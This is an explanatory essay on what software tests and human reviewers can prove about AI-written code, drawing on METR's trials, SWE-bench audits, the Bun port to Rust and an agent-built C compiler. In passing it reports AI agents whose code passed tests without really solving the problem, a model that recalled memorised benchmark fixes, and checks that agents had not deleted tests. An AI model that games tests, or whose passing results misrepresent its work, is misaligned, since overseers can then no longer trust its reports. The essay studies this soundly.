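People can also misjudge how much an AI system helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 participants were experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and change. They listed 246 real tasks in projects where they had worked for five years on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

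Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39 percent reduction, and those in machine learning 38 percent.

The developers otherwise estimated their work reasonably well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the real times at about 0.6, both with and without AI, but they misjudged AI's effect on those times. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may well feel like less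 time, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

METR (2026) did not find the same slowdown in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The estimated change in time per task with AI was −18 percent for the original developers (interval −38 to +9 percent) and −4 percent for the new ones (interval −15 to +9 percent). These results suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero.

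METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, because the people and tasks most likely to show a large one were missing from the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have kept other developers from joining. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

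Developers seem to have some sense of where AI helps, even though those in the first trial badly misjudged how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed data from the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 12 percent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall.

A programmer can also judge her own speed correctly but overestimate how much her team benefits, because colleagues have to review her work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. These are a vendor's figures and don't establish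 that AI caused the increases, but the programmer who delegated the work might never notice the extra reviewing, bugs and incidents.

### Evidence of distrust

Other research has found that people can also trust machines too little. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make an error avoid it even when it is better than the human alternative. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of 485 people used the chatbot once or not at all, and as a group they reported less trust in AI than the others.

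Whether people see the errors probably explains part of the difference. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, nobody told participants which answers were wrong, so they had little reason to distrust the AI. With feedback and pay, participants rejected twice as many wrong answers. But seeing errors does not always cause aversion. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw every error, and on average they revised their estimates too little, rather than too much as algorithm aversion would imply.

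The developers in METR's first trial were also wary of AI-written code. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's code suggestions. In a survey at the end, 75 percent said they read every line of AI-written code, 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it, and all of them said they had to modify it. When they could use AI, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Yet they wrongly believed that AI had made them faster, so their distrust of the code did not keep them from overrating the tool.

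The participants had unusually good reasons to read the AI's code carefully. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, another developer typically reviewed each change, and they knew the code well enough to recognise a bad edit. AI systems were also less reliable in early 2025. An accountant who has never used Python can't check her script by reading it, even if she distrusts it.

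### Puzzles and paid work

The most serious objection to Shaw and Nave's figures is that solving their puzzles is too unlike doing a job. The questions exploit a known weakness in human intuition, and wrong answers harmed nobody. The chatbot was wrong half the time, far more often than a system that people would keep using at work, and it gave no sign that it was unreliable. Participants might reasonably have assumed that the researchers had given them a chatbot that worked. Shaw and Nave also caution that they tested one kind of reasoning in a single session, and that people who use AI for months may learn when to doubt it.

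Professional work removes some of these problems. A caseworker knows the rules on benefits better than most people know trick questions, and she may have to explain a wrong decision to a tribunal. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were professionals doing a task close to their normal work, and their experience did not protect them from overreliance. This result suggests that overreliance is not limited to volunteers solving puzzles, although we can infer little from it about how common the problem is in other occupations.

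Work can also encourage overreliance in ways that a seven-question survey cannot. A caseworker whose AI system is wrong one time in fifty gets far fewer reminders to stay alert than if it were wrong half the time, and she may never learn about the errors she missed. Several developers in METR's second trial worked on something else while an agent finished its task. Parasuraman and Manzey linked this kind of divided attention to complacency.

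Long use of AI may also weaken people's ability to check its output. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that relying on such systems can make doctors perform worse without them. The study cannot rule out other causes, but it describes the loss of skill that Bainbridge expected in operators who only watch a machine.

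## What an automated software test shows

Unlike a human reviewer, who may tire or become complacent, an automated test makes the same comparison on every run, whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. A passing test shows only that one version of a program, in one setting, gave the expected output for one input. The program may still fail on other inputs, and the expected output may itself be wrong.

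The result also depends on the test having run properly. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes between a check that did not run reliably on the intended version of the work and one that ran but could not separate acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. In both cases, the test may pass whether or not the work is correct.

Suppose an online shop gives 10 percent off orders of 100 dollars or more. A programmer writes this rule in Python:

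```
def price(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The sign `>` means "greater than", so the code discounts only orders above 100. A customer whose order comes to exactly 100 pays 100 instead of 90. The programmer's tests use orders of 50, 150 and 200 and expect prices of 50, 135 and 180. All three pass. A test with an order of 100 would fail, but she has not written one.

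### From the compiler to the customer

Software teams usually run several kinds of checks to catch an error like this before it reaches customers. Many programming languages need a compiler, which translates code into instructions a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Type checks confirm that each operation gets the kind of value it needs, such as a number rather than text. Compilers often include them, and Python programmers can run them with a separate tool. These checks examine code without running it, so they also cover lines that are rarely used. A type check would reject code that calculates a discount on a customer's name, but it would accept the shop's faulty rule, because "greater than 100" is as valid a comparison as "100 or more".

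A unit test runs one small part of a program on its own, as the three tests of the discount rule do. Unit tests are fast, and a failure points to a small piece of code. They are good at finding mistakes in a calculation, such as a discount of 1 percent instead of 10, but only for inputs that someone chose to try. They also miss errors in how the parts fit together. If the shopping basket counts in cents and the discount rule works in dollars, the rule treats a 2-dollar order as 200 dollars and applies the discount, although both parts pass their own tests.

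Integration tests run several parts together and would reveal the confusion between cents and dollars. They are slower, so teams write fewer of them. They also cannot cover every combination of parts and inputs, and they often replace outside services with simple imitations. If the bank changes how its payment service works, a test that uses an imitation of the old service still passes.

Each time someone changes the code, regression tests check that whatever worked before still works. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) points out that this relies on the previous version being right. If a tool created the shop's regression tests by recording what the old code charged, the test for an order of 100 checks for a price of 100. It passes while the error remains and fails when somebody corrects it. Expected prices also become wrong when the shop changes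 the offer, for example by lowering the threshold to 80.

In a staged release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users before everyone else. This exposes the program to real orders and devices that nobody thought to test, and limits the number of people an error can harm. But the early users can still be harmed, and a rare error may not show up before the full release. If a fault affects one order in 50,000, the first 10,000 orders will probably not trigger it.

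Monitoring software continues to record crashes, response times and failed payments after the release, and the team can roll back to the previous version if these figures suddenly get worse. This works well for obvious faults. The shop's error causes no crash or delay, so the shop may learn of it only from a customer's complaint. Rolling back restores the old code, but it doesn't return the customer's 10 dollars, and it doesn't help if the old code contained the same error.

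Records of real use can also improve the earlier checks. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) presents Pankti, a tool that turns observations of a running program into new tests. The tests use inputs from real customers, but their expected outputs are the ones the program gave at the time, whether or not they were correct.

### Coverage and mutation testing

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. The shop's three tests reach 100 percent. The test with an order of 50 runs the last line, and the other two run the discount line. Together they also try both outcomes of the `if` condition, which programmers call full branch coverage.

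Full coverage did not reveal the error because it shows only that each line ran. If the programmer deleted the expected prices from all three tests, coverage would still be 100 percent, but the tests would fail only if the program crashed. Low coverage is more informative, since no test can find an error in a line it never runs.

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would fail if the code were different. A tool makes a small, deliberate change to the code, creating a mutant, and runs the test suite on it. It repeats this with many other changes. If any test fails, the suite has detected the mutant. If all the tests pass, the mutant survives, which means that the tests do not distinguish it from the original.

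| Change to the shop's code | Result of the tests at 50, 150 and 200 | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 150 and 200 fail | Detected |
| "Less than 100" instead of "greater than 100" | All fail | Detected |
| Threshold of 120 instead of 100 | All pass | Survives |
| "100 or more" instead of "greater than 100" | All pass | Survives |

The last mutant is the correct program. Both it and the faulty original pass the tests, so the tests cannot show which one the shop needs. The programmer can see that the two versions differ only at exactly 100 dollars, and she can look up the terms of the offer for that amount. She adds a test that expects a price of 90, sees it fail and corrects the code. She also needs a test just below the threshold, such as an order of 99.99 dollars. Without it, a mutant of the corrected code that gives the discount from 80 dollars would still survive.

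Some mutants survive because they don't change what the program does. If the shop sold only in whole dollars, replacing "greater than 100" with "101 or more" would have no effect, and a programmer could waste time looking for a test to detect it when none exists. Mutation testing is also slow, because the suite may have to run again for every mutant. With 10,000 mutants, a suite that takes one minute would need about a week on one computer. The tool also can only change code that exists. If the offer excludes gift cards and the programmer forgot to write that rule, there is no line about gift cards to change.

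### Where the expected answer comes from

The new test at 100 is useful only because the programmer knows from the terms of the shop's offer that the right price is 90. A source of right answers for a test, such as these terms, is called a test oracle. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding an oracle that can separate right behaviour from wrong for every input a tester might try.

Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour, and that may give no verdict in some cases. They compare it with an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound one lets some errors pass. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete one raises false alarms. In general, no practical oracle is both sound and complete.

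People may also disagree about what the right answer is. The shop's marketing manager may have written "over 100" on a poster and meant 100 or more. According to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), it is unreasonable to assume that a program has a single true oracle, because engineers and users may expect different things. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on language models as oracles, therefore treats the source of an oracle's authority as a separate question from its form and from how it computes a pass or a fail. None of the 14 earlier reviews it examined was organised by source of authority. Two tests that use the order of 100 can have the same form and compare the price in the same way, even if one takes its expected price from the offer and the other from the faulty code.

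People write some programs to find an answer they do not already have, such as how a new bridge will behave in a storm. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable". A tester can sometimes still recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of the cosine, which always lies between −1 and 1, so a result of 4.2 must be wrong. A crash is also usually a fault in any program. Checks like these are called partial oracles because they catch only some errors.

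Another partial oracle is a second program that does the same job. In differential testing, testers run both programs on the same input and investigate any difference in output. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) describes this technique as one of the two most influential partial oracles. Differential testing misses an error if both programs contain it, as they might if two programmers misread the same instructions.

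Property-based testing replaces individual expected answers with a general rule, which a tool checks on many generated inputs. One rule for the shop is that no customer pays more than the order total or less than 90 percent of it. The faulty code satisfies this rule. A stricter rule requires the price to be 90 percent of the total for every order of 100 or more. The faulty code fails this rule only at exactly 100. If the tool picks totals at random, to the cent, from 0.01 to 1,000 dollars, there are 100,000 possible totals, so a run of 1,000 orders has about a 1 percent chance of finding the error. If the programmer has thought of the threshold, she can set the tool to favour values near it.

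Metamorphic testing, the other technique that *Retromorphic Testing* singles out, checks how the results of several runs relate to one another. In an example from Barr and colleagues, a tester runs a program that calculates *e*ˣ on 0.3 and on −0.3. The tester does not need to know either result, because their product must be 1. Other researchers have tested search engines by checking that a search for pages containing either of two words returns at least as many pages as a search for one of them. In the shop, doubling an order of 100 or more should double its price. The faulty code charges 100 for an order of 100 and 180 for an order of 200, so the test reveals an error without anyone working out the right prices. However, the tester still has to try an order of 100, and code that gave everyone 5 percent off would satisfy the relation. People also usually have to find the relations themselves,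 and Barr and colleagues call automating this the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing.

When no automatic oracle is available, a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues counted 694 publications on test oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concerned oracles based on specifications and only 56 dealt with the lack of any automatic oracle, although most testers in industry have no formal specification. Human judgement can be unreliable. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Daikon, a tool that infers rules that seem to hold from a program's runs. People who classified these rules as correct or incorrect judged half of the incorrect ones to be correct.

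### What a clean record proves

Even with a perfect oracle, tests cover only a small part of what most programs can do. Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but there are about 18 quadrillion of them, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right.

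*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for programs with few enough inputs to try them all. A computer could check the discount rule on all 100,000 totals up to 1,000 dollars in moments, if it had a way to tell whether each result was correct. The shop's software as a whole also depends on the basket's contents, the date, the customer's address and much else, so nobody could test every combination.

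Dijkstra also pointed out that large programs need extremely reliable parts. If a program has *N* parts and each is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of about *p*ᴺ. A program with 1,000 parts, each 99.9 percent likely to be correct, has only about a 37 percent chance of being correct.

If a program passes a series of trials without failing, statistics can put an upper limit on its failure rate. If it fails on a fraction *q* of uses, and the trials are random and independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend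 this rule for *n* above 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service used a million times a day would fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, its developers would need three million clean trials. The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could well be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule to compare risks. A program with 300 clean trials has a limit ten times as high as one with 3,000, but it may be just as reliable.

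### When the trials are not random

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a case in which the conditions for this calculation were unusually good. The software had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely in an emergency, and the target was to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands to do so. The target could be this modest because the reactor had other lines of defence, including a simple secondary system that used no software. It was agreed that the operator's simulator could produce demands representative of real ones, and it was possible to judge every response correctly. Under those conditions, 4,603 demands in a row without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the software meets the target.

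The shop could easily get this wrong by testing 3,000 random orders, with every total from 0.01 to 1,000 dollars equally likely. The tests would probably all pass, because there is a 97 percent chance that none of the totals is exactly 100 dollars. But real customers may add small items to their baskets to reach the discount. If 2 percent of real orders come to exactly 100 dollars, the program overcharges twenty times as many orders as the limit of 1 in 1,000 allows. The calculation doesn't apply to real orders because the test orders weren't picked from the same mix of totals.

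The 3/*n* limit does not apply to a suite of 3,000 handwritten tests either, because the programmer did not draw them at random from real use. The suite may be better or worse evidence than the same number of random tests. The single test at 100 is more useful than thousands of random orders, but 3,000 variations on an order of 150 are little more useful than one.

A repaired program is a new program and has to be tested again. Littlewood and Wright argue that an early failure suggests that the software as a whole is less reliable, so the next test should be longer. By their rule, if the reactor software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must handle 5,635 demands without failure. If it fails on the last demand of the test, the repaired version must handle only another 2,033. They also note that software put through the same random test often enough will eventually pass, even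 if nobody repairs it. A pass is therefore weak evidence of a repair when a team has rerun a failing randomised test until it passed.

### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), applied the same kind of reasoning to systems such as aircraft controls. They considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours on average. One failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and would be too little evidence for a good estimate.

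Testing finds the easily triggered bugs early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Having several separately written programs vote on each output does not solve the problem either. Their combined failure rate is extremely low only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at the required level. Butler and Finelli's conclusion applies to fast systems with extreme reliability targets. Testing would take only about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day in use but can be run ten times a second in tests.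 Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### Formal proof

Dijkstra's alternative to the 10,000 years of testing was to reason about the mechanism's internal structure. A formal proof does this for a program by showing mathematically that the code meets a written specification for every possible input. A computer can check the proof.

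For the discount rule, the specification could set the price at 90 percent of the total if the total is 100 or more, and at the full total otherwise. The proof has to cover every possible total. The code meets the specification above 100, where it multiplies by 0.9, and below 100, where it returns the total. At exactly 100, the code returns 100 but the specification requires 90, so the proof fails, even if nobody thought to try an order of 100.

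But if the person who wrote the specification also believed that the discount began above 100, the proof of the faulty code would succeed. Many projects have no formal specification, and Barr and colleagues observe that specifications quickly go out of date. A specification can also omit important details. Ten percent off $100.05, for example, leaves $90.045, and a proof about exact numbers does not determine which way the shop should round.

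Proofs also take a lot of work. Dijkstra proved a simple loop correct and admitted that the pomp and length of his proof infuriated him. He thought it impractical to demand such a proof for every loop a programmer writes. Brucker (2016), in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, notes that full verification is often too expensive, although researchers have achieved it for complete operating system kernels, the central programs that control a computer's hardware.

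People who prove their programs correct still have reason to test them. The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned readers in 1977 to beware of bugs in his code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it" (quoted in a University of Washington lecture on testing, 2014). A proof of the discount rule assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully and that the basket sends the right total. A test order of 100 dollars, placed through the real shop, would check both assumptions for that order.

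## Whether tests catch the errors in AI-written code

To find out what tests miss in AI-written code, METR paid four maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 pull requests in March 2026. AI agents had written the pull requests for three widely used Python projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. An automated grader had passed 265 of them and failed the other 31. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

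### How METR compared tests with maintainers

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, someone had reported a problem, and a programmer had later written a fix and tests to go with it. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grader then runs two sets of tests on the agent's version. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other set contains regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

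METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them which changes came from people. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI-written code by 0.68, so an agent whose code the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50 percent. On this scale, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

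These two gaps imply that the agents passed the grader on somewhat under 60 percent of the problems, and that the maintainers would have merged their code on a little under a quarter. The maintainers would therefore have accepted about four in ten of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, compared with about seven in ten of the human-written changes, which also passed. METR cautions against treating this as a direct comparison between people and AI, because the human authors could revise their work after comments from reviewers, while each agent had one attempt.

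### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not solve the problem or contained a bug, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Only the first two mean that the tests missed an error. Code of poor quality may work but be long-winded or ignore the project's conventions. The 24-point gap is therefore larger than the share of faulty code that passed the tests.

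The maintainers' objections varied with the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 gained little in overall acceptance, but more of its failures were changes that passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect.

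METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as good enough if the maintainer judged it at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 percent of the human-written changes met this standard. The agents' unadjusted score was still 24 points below their score with the automated grader, so maintainers' fussiness about final details does not explain the whole gap.

Unlike in normal reviews, the maintainers could not run the tests themselves, and METR told them the code had passed. They may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the AI-written code look better than it would have in a real review. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to large changes.

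METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and it explicitly does not claim that agents are unable to write code that maintainers would accept. The agents had only one attempt, and they might well have corrected their work if they had received the maintainers' comments. This limitation matters less if the question is what a passing test proves. A programmer who merges an agent's first version because it passed the tests gets the kind of code the maintainers reviewed.

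The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and several generations have followed it. It is hard to predict from the study how they would do. The gap between the grader and the maintainers seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but this trend was statistically weak. When METR included only the models that had been the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

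### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject working code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them reliably in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or problem description in 59.4 percent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark). OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark, but it published examples that others can check.

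In one of them, a user asked for pylint, a tool that examines Python code, to show the types of values in its diagrams. The programmer who fixed this happened to write a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, although the name never appears in the user's report. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what its code does. Tests in 35.5 percent of the audited problems were too strict in this way.

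In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. In one problem, a function in the mathematics library SymPy missed a solution to certain equations. The original programmer had fixed two other faults in the same pull request, so the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the fault described but failed the tests because of the other two.

Before the audit, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's problems were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Among the AI-written changes that failed the grader, METR's maintainers had found a wrongly rejected one on only 1 of 27 problems. But that sample is too small to be conclusive, since the 95 percent confidence interval reaches about 19 percent. The maintainers were also judging whether they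 would merge the code, so they might have turned down a working solution for its style.

A model can also pass a test because it has memorized the answer. The projects in SWE-bench Verified are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible from their descriptions. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions. Memorization doesn't help in the same way when someone delegates a new feature, because nobody has published the solution.

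OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of software engineers counted 249. By then, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23 to 80 percent in eight months.

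Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the supervised agents in 4.1 percent. The true share may be higher, because the engineers reviewed only 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious, partly by examining failed attempts, and weak tests produce few failures. The audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar limitation, since a problem with weak tests would have looked easy and stayed out of the sample.

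OpenAI traces many of these faults to the tests' origin in pull requests. A programmer writes such tests to confirm that her own change works, so she has no reason to make them accept every other correct solution or catch mistakes she did not make. Most companies' test suites grew the same way.

### The port of Bun

Tests look much more effective in the best-documented large project of 2026, which involved Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript and TypeScript. Users download Bun more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it by hand in 2021 in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler rejects many such mistakes.

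*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product. Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

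The agents first translated each of the 1,448 files as literally as possible. Two more instances of Claude then checked every file for errors. They saw the new code but not the reasoning of the agent that had written it, and they were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found that the program would release the same memory twice when it closed a connection to another process. The Rust compiler had accepted this code. Other agents then worked through the errors the compiler reported, and then the failing tests.

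The test suite suited this task unusually well. It was written in TypeScript, so it could run on the Rust version without changes. It existed before the port began, so the agents did not have to write the tests used to check their work. On one version of Linux, it made about 1.39 million comparisons in 60,624 tests. When the suite first ran on the continuous integration service, 972 test files contained failures, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, after confirming that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

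At least one test failed because the new Rust version of Bun was better than the old Zig version. The test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun returned an error message, because the Zig version ran out of working memory on such files. The Rust version needed less memory and read the file without an error.

### What escaped Bun's tests

By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the port, and the team had fixed all of them. Most of the failures came from lines of code that look almost the same in both languages but behave differently. He describes four in detail.

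| Cause | What users saw | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rust removes certain checks from the released program, and one of them also did necessary work | Live updating of web pages broke | Only in the released program, in some projects that use React |
| Rust stops the program where the Zig code ignored a stray byte | Reading a text stopped the program | Only with one text encoding and an odd number of bytes |
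| An agent left a temporary value of 64 in place of 2,048 | The program crashed | Only in projects with a very large number of files |
| The program handled colour codes after inserting a package's name instead of before | "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | Only in one interactive command |

All four errors needed special conditions to appear. The missing check did no harm in the debug version, which programmers use to look for faults, so a test on that version could not have found it. The temporary value, marked as a stand-in by a comment in the code, lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, still far more than a typical test would use.

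After the new version passed the whole test suite, Sumner was confident enough to merge it but not to release it. Over the next three months, the team added other checks, including fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. The tool ran the parts of Bun that read files and other text 100 billion times, which led to about 15 more fixes. Some of those bugs may also have been in the Zig version.

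A few users also ran the new version before its general release. Claude Code switched to it in June, and Sumner reports that barely anyone noticed. Prisma, a software company that ran its hosting service on Bun, repeated a test that had exposed a memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the new version's never exceeded roughly 118 megabytes in 4,096 rounds. This is good evidence that the leak was gone, but the fact that few people noticed Claude Code's switch is weaker evidence that everything else worked.

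The general release, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, the notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), listed at least 12 further errors that first appeared in 1.4.0. One cut off downloads before the user's chosen time limit, and another could lose the end of a file if the server closed the connection early. Version 1.4.0 also contained many new features, so the port did not necessarily cause these errors. But they show that a suite with more than a million comparisons can pass on a version that breaks some users' programs.

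### A compiler built by agents

In the Bun project, the old program showed what the new one should do. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave agents a task with no earlier program to translate. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. They worked for two weeks in early 2026 with little human intervention, at a cost of just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

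Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests rather than on the compiler. He wrote that the check on the agents' work must be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites and added tests for the kinds of mistakes he saw the agents make. The finished compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in most of these suites. The remaining failures matter more in a compiler than in most programs because a faulty compiler can introduce errors into any software it compiles.

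The suites consisted of many small tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. But translating the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, was one huge task, and all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug. Carlini solved this with a form of differential testing. He used GCC, an established C compiler, to translate most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to translate the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files translated by the new compiler. If it failed, he moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again, until only a few suspect files remained. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler translated two particular files together, so he also had to search for such pairs.

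Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing functions when they added new ones. Carlini set up continuous integration and stricter rules to stop them from submitting such changes. This helped, but new features and bug fixes still frequently broke something, and he could not fix several of the compiler's remaining faults. The agents never wrote a small enough version of one component needed to start Linux on ordinary PC processors, so the compiler uses GCC for that step. The code it produces also runs more slowly than GCC's with all optimizations turned off, which a test that only compares a program's results would not reveal.

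Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini was more uneasy. He wrote that with systems that work alone, "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done", when it rarely is.

Both projects started with a detailed account of correct behaviour, which most new software lacks. Bun's agents had to reproduce an existing program, and Carlini's could compare their compiler with GCC. The agents in METR's study had to change what a program did, and only the few tests that came with the original fix covered the new behaviour. A company that asks an agent for a feature nobody has built before is closer to METR's case, even if its regression tests are excellent, because somebody has to decide what the feature should do and write tests for it. If the agent also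 does this, its tests may repeat its own misunderstandings.

### Security and later changes

A functional test checks that a program does what it should for a legitimate user, but a security fault often also lets someone do something they shouldn't. Suppose the online shop has a page where customers can see their past orders, and the page's web address ends in the order number. The test opens a customer's own order and passes if the right items appear. It would still pass if the customer could read a stranger's order by changing the number in the address. To catch that fault, someone would have to think of this trick and write another test for it.

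Bun had a subtler fault of this kind until version 1.4.1. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it checks the other computer's certificate to make sure it has reached the right computer. Bun could check the certificate against a name supplied with the request instead of the name in the web address. Many programs that forward requests copy that name from the incoming request, so an outsider could influence which identity Bun accepted. Ordinary connections worked normally. The fault may well be older than the port, and Sumner notes that another widely used JavaScript tool behaves the same way.

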